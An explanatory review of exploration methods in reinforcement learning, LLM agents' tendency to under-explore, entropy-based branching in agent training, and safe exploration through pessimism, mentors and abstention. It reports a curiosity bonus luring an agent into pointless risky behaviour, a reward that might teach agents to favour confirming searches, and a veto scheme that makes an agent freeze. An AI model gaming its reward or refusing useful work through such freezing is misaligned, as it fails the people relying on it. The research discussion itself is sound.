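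**Visit counts.** The bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state, so it rewards going where the agent has rarely been. In large problems N is almost always zero, which makes every state look equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a pseudo-count. A density model, which learns how common different images are, gives an image probability ρ before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards. The pseudo-count is

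N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.100 to 0.109, the pseudo-count is about 10, as if the agent had seen the image ten times. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.010, the pseudo-count is only 0.11, and the bonus is about nine times as large. Similar images share probability, so an image can count as partly familiar the first time it appears.

**Prediction-error curiosity** rewards the agent for reaching observations that its world model predicts poorly. The bonus is the squared difference between the predicted and actual next observation.

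**Random network distillation.** In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x) with no particular meaning. The second trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers, and its squared error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², is the exploration bonus. Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus rewards unfamiliar observations. The agent doesn't have to predict what will happen next.

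**Ensemble disagreement.** The bonus for an action is the variance of an ensemble's predictions for it. This rewards the agent for collecting real data where the networks disagree, whereas the methods described earlier discard simulated data there.

### The record on Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers long tested these ideas on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to find keys and treasure. The first level has 24 rooms, and points are rare. Most earlier agents scored close to zero, but an agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained with pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames of play.

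Random network distillation then averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. The same learning method scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a prediction-error bonus. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, without the game's points, and these agents still found more than half the rooms. But the method failed on Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, where it scored −3. It also rarely solved the end of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must save two keys for the final doors instead of using them on easier ones.

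Later methods did far better by searching for good sequences of play before training a policy. *Go-Explore* (2019) stores interesting states, returns to promising ones, and explores from there. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that this method substantially beat the human world record of 1.2 million points when given knowledge specific to the game, and averaged 43,791 without it.

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) raised that figure to 196,312. They argue that training a policy to maximize a bonus is inefficient because the bonus keeps changing as places become familiar. Their method instead runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program resets it to the state of the surviving copy with the most points, breaking ties by highest uncertainty. A second stage trains a policy on the best sequences,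 starting near the end of each and working backwards. On Pitfall!, the resulting policies averaged 101,972.

The new method isn't directly comparable to the 2018 agent because it needs a simulator that can return to saved states, which a physical robot usually can't do. It also still needs an uncertainty measure. Mhammedi and Cohan use the error from random network distillation, and exploration failed when they removed it.

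### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus fails when the world contains unpredictable noise. An agent watching random static on a television can never predict the next image, so its error stays high and it keeps earning the bonus, even though it has nothing to learn from the static.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At a doorway, the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where its prediction error never went away.

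Random network distillation avoids this particular trap because the numbers it predicts depend only on the image in front of the agent. But random images can be new every time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a randomly changing number to the observations in one room of a four-room maze. An agent with the distillation bonus spent two to four times as long there as an agent that learned by pursuing goals. The effect on task success was smaller, with a drop of about 11% for the agent with the bonus and 8% for the goal-pursuing agent.

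An uncertain agent can try the actions whose outcomes its networks disagree about most. Suppose an action sends a ball to position 0 or position 10 with equal chance. After enough examples, the networks all predict the average, 5, and are always wrong by 5. A bonus based on squared prediction error would stay at 25, but one based on the variance between the networks' predictions would be zero.

Another answer is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error that the robot arms' meta-controller also used to decide when to plan. If the error for a corridor drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the bonus is 0.3, while static whose error stays at 1.0 earns no bonus. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses a second network to estimate how large the previous model's error would have been, and its bonus compares the logarithms of the previous and current errors.

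In one test, the agent controlled a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and recorded how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Regions reached without noise | Regions reached with noise | Relative drop |
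|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress covered the most ground under noise, but without noise it covered less than disagreement did. Its lead under noise is uncertain because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely. Disagreement lost a third of its coverage under noise, even though in theory noise should not affect it. A likely reason is that the networks need many samples before they settle on the same average, and until then noise makes their predictions differ too.

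### Curiosity as a self-assigned reward

An exploration bonus is a reward that the agent gives itself, so how well it explores depends on how accurately it measures what it doesn't know. The upper-confidence rule bases that measure on a count of past tries, which is hard to get wrong. In the larger systems, a neural network estimates it, and nothing outside the agent checks the estimate.

An agent that overestimates its uncertainty about a place goes there and collects data, which shrinks the bonus unless noise keeps it high. If it underestimates its uncertainty, it has no reason to go, so it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. For example, if all the networks in an ensemble wrongly predict that a door is locked, their disagreement is zero and the agent may never try the handle.

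A bonus can also distract an agent from its task even when it measures what its designers intended. Burda and colleagues observed that once their agent had collected the points it had learned to get, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. They suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

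Better training wouldn't necessarily fix this. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analysed agents that maximise their bonuses perfectly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, at an unknown time, or never ring. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and keeping a display on. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off the display. The display shows partly random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

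The agent can learn something it couldn't work out otherwise only if it chooses to inspect. But an agent rewarded for surprise or for empowerment, meaning its influence over what it will observe, always chooses the display. An agent with a count bonus does too if its score covers at least 64 steps.

Over any fixed number of steps, a reward for information gain (the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which possible world it is in) favours inspection. A reward for how far the agent's beliefs move can instead lead it to learn less. Viteri and colleagues compare one action that reveals four unknown bits at once with another that reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 for the first and 3 for the second. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so the agent chooses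 the second.

Viteri and colleagues also proved that a strictly more informative way of exploring always earns a larger total information-gain bonus if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each one some probability. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose list of possible worlds omits the real one. It may become certain of a wrong explanation, after which its bonus is zero however much it still has to learn.

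## Do language models try more when they are unsure?

Upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and exploration bonuses all make an agent try uncertain options. A language model working as an agent usually has no such rule. It reads a record of what it has tried and writes its next action, so how much it explores depends on what it learned in training. In most tests so far, models have explored too little.

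### Settling early

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave bandit tasks to Gemma 2, a family of open Google models from 2024, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The prompt described a room of coloured buttons, listed the reward from each earlier press and asked for the next press. Over 64 tasks with ten buttons and 50 presses each, models of all three sizes tried about 25% of the buttons when they answered without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the larger two tried 65%. The models rarely tried a new button after about ten presses, so the 50-press limit doesn't explain why they left buttons untried.

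The smallest model also tended to repeat its past choices. When one button made up most of the record, the model chose it again 96% of the time, even if that button gave low rewards, and became more certain with each repetition. The largest model did this only 14% of the time, but it still favoured the best button it had already tried.

The cause doesn't seem to be ignorance of better methods. When Schmied and colleagues told the largest model to work out the upper-confidence rule before each press, 87% of its calculations identified the right button. After a correct calculation, though, it pressed that button only about 21% of the time, and roughly 60% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The model could also use information it was given. When a program pressed every button once at the start, the model then did almost as well as the upper-confidence rule.

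Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, with rewards from the bandit tasks, and regret fell for both. The smallest model's coverage first dropped and then rose, ending 12% higher after 30,000 updates. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button during training raised coverage from about 50% to 70%. Reasoning was still important, because a model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that reasoned.

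### More attempts, little improvement

A larger budget doesn't necessarily fix this. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built three search tasks with tempting but inferior solutions that are easy to find early:

- **HillSearch** hides a curve with seven low peaks and one tall, narrow one. The model picks a point and learns the curve's height there.
- **TreeSearch** hides rewards in a tree. Some branches start well and then level off, while others start badly and end well.
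- **MaxSatSearch** asks for true-or-false values for 15 variables and reports how many of 120 hidden conditions they meet. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one that requires four particular values.

For comparison, each task has a heuristic of a few lines of code that explores at random and builds on good results. The table gives the best solution found within 48 queries, as a share of the maximum, averaged over at least 40 runs.

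| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Simple heuristic | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The heuristics scored highest on every task, although Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, came close on TreeSearch. More reasoning did not help GPT-5 mini. The full GPT-5 ran only at minimal reasoning effort, so its scores may understate what it can do.

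A closer look at Qwen2.5-7B showed that it got stuck on MaxSatSearch by changing only a few variables at a time. Small changes to a wrong answer give almost no hint about the four crucial values, because those values don't affect any other condition. A completely random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so 24 random guesses would succeed at least once 79% of the time.

JafariRaviz and colleagues then split the 48 queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. Four runs of 12 queries raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94, because a run that entered a bad branch no longer used up the whole budget. For example, if a run of 48 queries succeeds 20% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of four short runs succeeds 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time. In principle, a well-planned single run could do at least as well, since it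 could make all the same queries. The gains were uneven, and GPT-5's MaxSatSearch score fell from 0.78 to 0.76.

Replacing the growing record with periodic summaries also helped. With six summaries, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch. But the summaries showed which parts of the range the model hadn't searched, so part of the improvement came from the program that wrote them.

### The names of the options

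The wording of a task can also suppress exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) used bandits with three options, with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main tests the rewards had no random variation, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The researchers varied the options' names. Some were meaningless codes such as "f4tjo5", while others were words such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", assigned either correctly or with the top and bottom names swapped.

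The table shows regret for the task of choosing a field to farm, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best field and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| | Meaningless codes | Correct ranks | Swapped ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The upper-confidence rule, which ignores names, scored 0.15. A model can reasonably start with a field called "Highest", but staying there for the whole task is a mistake when looking at each of the others once would reveal a better field. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task with misleading product names.

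Turning the rewards negative by subtracting 100 from each one also made models explore much more, even though it left the best option and the gaps between options unchanged. Austin and colleagues suggest that models have learned to expect rewards on a certain scale and treat a negative number as a sign of failure. Warning the models that names could mislead made them explore slightly more, and adding an instruction to explore had a much larger effect. Both changes usually increased regret when the names were helpful.

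The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs. All three studies also used small or medium-sized models, or GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They are good evidence that models from 2024 to early 2026 often explored too little, but they don't establish that the strongest models of late 2026 do.

### Branching after a tool call

Developers can also make a model explore more during training by choosing where it makes extra attempts. In the GRPO method described earlier, a model makes several complete attempts at each question. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, instead start some attempts partway through, at points where the model seems unsure. Their method, ARPO, measures this by token entropy:

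H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%. Dong and colleagues found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns a result, and rises more after a web search than after a Python calculation.

ARPO uses this rise to divide up a fixed number of attempts:

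1. The model starts some complete attempts, and the program records the entropy at the start of each.
2. After each tool call, the model writes a few more tokens, and the program calculates ΔH, the normalised change in entropy since the start.
3. The program computes P = α + β·ΔH, where α is a base level and β sets how much entropy matters.
4. If P exceeds a threshold τ, the program starts extra continuations from that point. Otherwise the attempt simply goes on.
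5. If any of the budget for extra continuations is left at the end, the model spends it on new complete attempts.

This example uses invented settings of α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.5. An agent looking for a scientist's birthplace first uses Python to work out a date, and ΔH is 0.1. P is 0.35, so the attempt continues without branching. A search then finds two scientists with the same name, and ΔH rises to 0.6. P is now 0.60, so the program starts two extra continuations from the search result.

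Suppose the original attempt follows the wrong scientist and fails, one extra continuation follows the right scientist and succeeds, and the other fails. If just these three form a group, their rewards are 0, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. All three share the steps before the split, so those steps receive the average advantage of zero. Training therefore concentrates on what the model did after seeing the two names. With three separate attempts, training would also have reinforced or discouraged earlier steps that had nothing to do with the difference in reward.

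On ten mathematics and knowledge tasks, ARPO scored 1.8 to 4.2 points higher on average, depending on the model, than the best of three methods that use only complete attempts. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, it needed half as many tool calls as GRPO during training. Results got worse when ARPO relied too heavily on entropy or used its whole budget on complete attempts.

ARPO uses its internal signal, entropy, only to choose where to try again. The reward comes mainly from comparing the final answer with a known one, so a mistaken entropy reading wastes attempts but doesn't make a wrong answer count as right.

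### Decisions and wording

An agent can waste attempts by repeatedly branching from the same one. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao et al., 2025) reports that 93.4% of ARPO's branches came from one to three attempts per question. High-entropy tool calls often occur in a row, so a single attempt in which the model is unsure can use up the branching budget.

Their method, AEPO, reduces P after each consecutive branch. If the penalty were 20% per branch in the birthplace example, an attempt that had already branched twice in a row would have P = 0.60 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36, which is below the threshold. AEPO also runs one attempt in advance to see whether the question or the tool results cause more uncertainty. It then sets the number of complete attempts to

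m = k · σ(β(H_question − H_tools))

where k is the total budget, σ is a function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and β again sets sensitivity. With k = 16 and equal entropies, the model makes eight complete attempts and leaves eight for branches. If the tool results have higher entropy by 1 and β is 1, it makes about four and leaves twelve.

Qwen3-14B scored 47.6% with AEPO and 43.7% with ARPO on GAIA, a test of assistant tasks that often require web searches. AEPO also changes how the model learns from high-entropy tokens, so better branching may not explain the whole gain.

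Neither method checks what the model is unsure about. A model choosing between "big" and "large" can have the same entropy as one choosing between two scientists, but only the second choice affects the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *APPO* that the highest-entropy tokens included useful reasoning words such as "verify" but also many rare nouns, such as the names of months. When they restarted attempts from different tokens, higher entropy did not reliably lead to more varied outcomes.

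APPO therefore looks for branching points throughout the text, not only after tool calls, and ranks them by

score = z(Ω) · z(H)

where z means that the program rescales each quantity relative to its average in that attempt. Ω measures how much more likely the current policy is to write the words that followed than the slightly older policy that wrote them. If recent training has made a continuation more likely, the choice that led to it probably matters. The formula has an odd property, since two below-average values also multiply to a positive score.

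On five knowledge tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, APPO averaged 58.1 and ARPO 52.7. A version of APPO that ranked tokens by entropy alone scored 56.3, so about two-thirds of the improvement over ARPO remained without APPO's new score for ranking tokens. That share probably came from searching the whole text and from changes in how APPO assigns credit.

Token entropy takes little compute to measure, but a high value is only a hint that a decision may be nearby. Entropy can be high because the model lacks knowledge or because it could phrase the same thing in many ways. It can also be low when the model lacks knowledge, as with the small Gemma model that grew more certain of a bad button the more often it appeared in the record. Restarting from the same point several times and checking whether the outcomes differ is a more direct test, but doing this at every token would take far too much compute.

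### Rewarding tool calls that reduce entropy

Entropy can also indicate whether a tool call was useful. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the average entropy of the model's reasoning before and after each call, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether the call had provided useful information. On average, entropy fell after good calls and rose after poor ones.

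They turned this into two rewards. The first multiplies the final answer's score by the share of tool calls that reduced entropy, which discourages unnecessary calls. If the answer is fully correct and three of four calls reduced entropy, the reward is 0.75. The second gives each call the final answer's score, plus a bonus if the call reduced entropy. Both rewards require a known correct answer, unlike methods that use entropy or confidence as the whole reward.

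The bonus version's average accuracy on five reasoning tasks was 3.5 points higher than the best alternative's with Qwen2.5-7B, and 1.6 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B. ARPO and AEPO scored about a point below plain GRPO in the same tests on Qwen2.5-7B, so the advantage of entropy-based branching may depend on the tasks and search tools.

ARPO explores where entropy rises, while this method rewards calls that are followed by a drop in entropy. The two are often compatible because they measure entropy over different stretches of text. Suppose entropy averages 0.35 before a search, 0.9 over the first 20 tokens after it and 0.2 over the next 180. ARPO could branch at the initial jump, and the call would still get the bonus because the average over all 200 tokens is 0.27, which is below 0.35.

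ARPO and the entropy-reduction reward conflict when a useful result leaves the model less sure. In the birthplace example, discovering that two scientists share a name is progress, but it may raise entropy for the rest of the reasoning. ARPO would then explore further from that point, while the entropy-reduction reward would give no bonus. An agent trained with that reward might learn to prefer searches that confirm what it already believes.

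The drop in entropy also became a less useful signal after training. Li and colleagues examined three web-search tasks and found that, in the version that discourages unnecessary calls, poor calls reduced entropy more on average after training than good calls had before it. Good calls still reduced entropy more than poor ones, but the reward depends only on whether entropy fell, so more poor calls could earn it.

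### Letting another procedure explore

Another option is to leave the exploration strategy to a known algorithm and use the language model only for individual steps. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with posterior sampling, which extends the Thompson sampling described earlier to tasks with several steps. Three copies of a language model divide the work:

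- One keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is.
- One reads the summary and proposes a single plausible account of how the task works.
- One acts as if that account were true.

After each attempt, the first copy updates the summary. In the word game Wordle, the plausible account is a word that fits the clues so far. The agent explores without being instructed to, because the proposed account changes from one attempt to the next as long as several remain plausible.

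This agent explored more effectively than three other language-model designs in Wordle and in a game of guessing a three-digit code. Its performance still depended on the underlying model. In a small task where the agent had to swim up a river and attempts to move against the current often failed, it did badly with GPT-4o but matched the classical algorithm with o1-mini, a model trained to reason. Planning problems returned when the river was longer. In a five-option bandit, Arumugam and Griffiths had to make the proposing copy's output more random than usual, because otherwise it often just favoured the option with the most successes so far.

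The procedure also depends on the starting list of possibilities. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o's initial list of likely faults sometimes left out the real fault, and the agent then had no reliable way to find it. The agent did far better when the list was guaranteed to include the real fault.

Another approach is to have a different system explore and train the language model on the results. Schmied and colleagues recorded 32,000 runs of the upper-confidence rule and trained their smallest Gemma model to imitate them, which brought its regret close to that of the rule. SCOUT, a method from 2026, has small, fast learners explore and then distils their experience into the large model. This is useful when each action by the large model is slow or expensive, because small learners can make many more failed attempts. However, they need a task they can practise with little time or money,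 and a large model trained on their experience may still stop exploring too early on a task the small learners never tried.

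## When should an uncertain agent ask or hold back instead of trying?

An agent that uses an exploration method accepts bad trials in order to gain information. That makes sense if the agent can use the information later, but some mistakes end the task or do lasting damage. When such a mistake is possible, the agent may do better to ask someone or do nothing.

Most guarantees for trial-and-error learning assume that no mistake is irreversible. The proof for the upper-confidence rule assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so one bad choice never loses more than a point. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes similar assumptions for tasks with several steps. These usually say that someone resets the agent after each attempt, or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Some researchers instead compare the agent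 only with the best it could still do from its current state. A robot at the bottom of a lake meets that standard whatever it does, because no action would help it.

No learning rule can guarantee a good result without some assumption. Plaut and colleagues show this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart, and falling back on stored values doesn't help because it has tried neither.

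### When a trial costs more than it teaches

Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 trips left and earns 1 point for each trip by its usual road. It could try a shortcut once and then keep to whichever route is better. The shortcut is equally likely to earn 1.02 or 0.9 points per trip. Trying it gives an expected total of 0.5 × 1,020 + 0.5 × 999.9 ≈ 1,010 points, so the information is worth about 10 points.

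Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the robot falls into a canal on the shortcut and never works again, which lowers the chance of the 0.9 outcome to 48%. The expected total is 0.5 × 1,020 + 0.48 × 999.9 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 990, so the robot should stay on the road. If a crane could lift the robot out with a loss of only 5 points, the total would return to about 1,010 and the trial would again be worthwhile.

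Even with 100,000 trips left, exploration isn't worthwhile here, because the information is worth about 1,000 points and the expected loss from the canal is about 2,000. A longer future normally favours exploration, because the agent runs a trial once and benefits from the result many times.

### Exploring from a safe starting point

Researchers call this problem safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can forbid a few actions they know are dangerous, but a robot in a complicated environment will meet dangers that nobody listed.

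Since then, one line of work has had the agent start in a region that its designers know is safe and expand it cautiously. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), each state s has a safety score that must not fall below a limit h. The agent may add s to its safe region only if

l(s′) − L‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible score of a state s′ that the agent already has information about, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change with distance. If l(s′) is 5, h is 2 and L is 1.5 per metre, the agent may go up to 2 metres from s′. With high probability it never enters an unsafe state, provided the starting region is safe and L is correct. But it may never reach a safe area beyond a gap that it can't certify as safe.

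*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples several plausible models of how a robot moves and requires the robot's behaviour to be safe in all of them. This approximates the worst case over every possible model, which would be too hard to compute. Exploration with this method was safe in simulation and on real robots. However, a small sample can miss a danger that appears in only a few plausible models.

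### Acting on the worst plausible model

A pessimistic agent judges each course of action by the worst model it still finds plausible, which is the opposite of the upper-confidence rule's optimism. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out what such an agent could guarantee with unlimited computing power.

Their agent begins with a list of possible world models, which may be infinite, and gives each a probability. It also has a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe, and a similar list of policies the mentor might be following. The true world and the mentor's true policy must be on the lists. At each step:

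1. The agent updates the probabilities and takes the likeliest world models until their total exceeds a fraction β.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, according to their probabilities, and computes how well that policy would do in that world.
4. It lets the mentor act if the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

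The following invented numbers show how β changes the agent's choice.

| | Probability | Familiar policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| World model 2 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| World model 3 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Worst case, β = 0.6 (model 1 only) | | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Worst case, β = 0.95 (models 1 and 2) | | 0.6 | 0.5 |

An agent that maximises average reward and a mildly pessimistic agent would both choose the new policy, but an agent with β = 0.95 prefers the familiar policy.

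Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of deferring falls toward zero. Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, as long as a program within set limits of time and memory could recognise it. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

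where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the true world model. The constant c comes from the proof, which imagines a copy of the true world in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the copy makes exactly the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can count against it. Its probability therefore stays at c times that of the true model. If β is high enough to keep the copy on the plausible list, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

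This works even if the designers never thought of E, but it can require a β very close to 1. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, which would raise the probability of the true model.

Such an agent may never do anything useful. It avoids unprecedented good events for the same reason it avoids bad ones, and at a high β it may leave nearly every decision to its mentor for a long time. Cohen acknowledges in a forum post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting. In earlier experiments by Gaskett, which Cohen and Hutter cite, extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

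But pessimism doesn't always reduce the agent to imitation. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, at any level of pessimism. A more serious limit, which also applies to exploring for information gain, is that the agent can become certain of a wrong model if the true world isn't on its list.

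A cheaper form of pessimism is useful when an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't run new trials to correct its mistakes. MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a policy inside a learned world model but lowers the reward wherever the model seems unreliable:

r̃ = r̂ − λu

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u estimates the model's error from an ensemble of networks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. With λ = 1, an unfamiliar manoeuvre with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 counts as 6. A familiar one with a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as 7.5, so the agent prefers the familiar one. But if the networks are all confidently wrong about the unfamiliar manoeuvre, u will be small, and so will the penalty.

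### When an agent's values conflict

An agent can predict an outcome well and still be unsure whether that outcome is good. Byrnes's *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* considers future AI systems that learn somewhat as the human brain does. In his account, a plan combines many familiar pieces, each with its own predicted reward based on past experience. The agent is conflicted when one piece has a high predicted reward and another has a very negative one.

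Byrnes proposes scoring a plan by the lowest of its predictions, so that any piece can veto it. Suppose an assistant considers moving a customer's files to a cheaper server. Finishing early scores 8, saving money scores 3, and exposing private data scores −6. The average is about 1.7, which makes the plan look acceptable, but the minimum is −6, so the assistant does nothing if doing nothing scores 0. Developers could also pause the system when it is conflicted, examine what it would do if each side of the conflict won, and reinforce the choice they prefer.

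The veto becomes more restrictive as plans get longer. If each piece has an independent 2% chance of triggering a mistaken objection, a plan with 50 pieces has a 64% chance of a false veto. A less sensitive threshold would let more plans through, including some bad ones, and Byrnes does not know where to set the threshold. A commenter suggested that preserving options and gathering information might be a better default than inaction. Byrnes agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy, but was more concerned about systems that people can't yet trust to choose for themselves. Byrnes presents the proposal as speculative and reports no experiments. The proposal also assumes that the system starts with good intuitions, because a harmful plan that triggers no objection passes.

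### Asking for help

A mentor can tell an agent about a dangerous action without the agent having to try it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how many questions this takes. In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of all the payoffs. A good average isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

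The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be perfect, and when asked shows what it would do in the current situation. The agent never observes the payoffs. It relies instead on an assumption called local generalization, which limits how much worse it can do by copying what the mentor did in a similar situation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and L limits how quickly the mentor's advice becomes less reliable with distance.

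This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues constructed cases where the right action switches back and forth between many narrow ranges of situations, and the agent can't learn anything about one range from an answer in another. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the risks add up. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

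The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. That algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers. The agent takes the action if the mentor chose it in a similar past situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to keep the algorithm accurate. As the number of rounds grows, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor shrink toward zero.

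The agent may still ask questions very often. In the 2025 follow-up, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The table shows the share of rounds this would be if every other factor in the bound were 1.

| Rounds | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 46% | 66% |
| 1 million | 3% | 32% | 53% |
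| 100 million | 1% | 22% | 43% |

The follow-up also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Over a long enough period, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even though nobody resets it and some errors are permanent.

Neither guarantee includes a penalty for the time an agent spends waiting for help. A surgeon may be able to take over from a robot within seconds, but a car that meets something strange at high speed has no time to ask. A company with a million agents would also need many mentors.

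The agent must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat the spots as similar and act confidently when it should have asked.

### Holding back when nobody can answer

An agent with no mentor to ask may still be able to abstain. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) analysed an agent whose policy already works in familiar situations. In each round it either follows the policy, which earns at most 1 but may lose any amount, or abstains and earns 0. They proved that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss.

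The solution is to act only within a trusted region around the familiar case and always abstain outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, which is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. The agent can tolerate mistakes inside the region, so it is optimistic there. It divides the region into cells and keeps acting in each one until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful.

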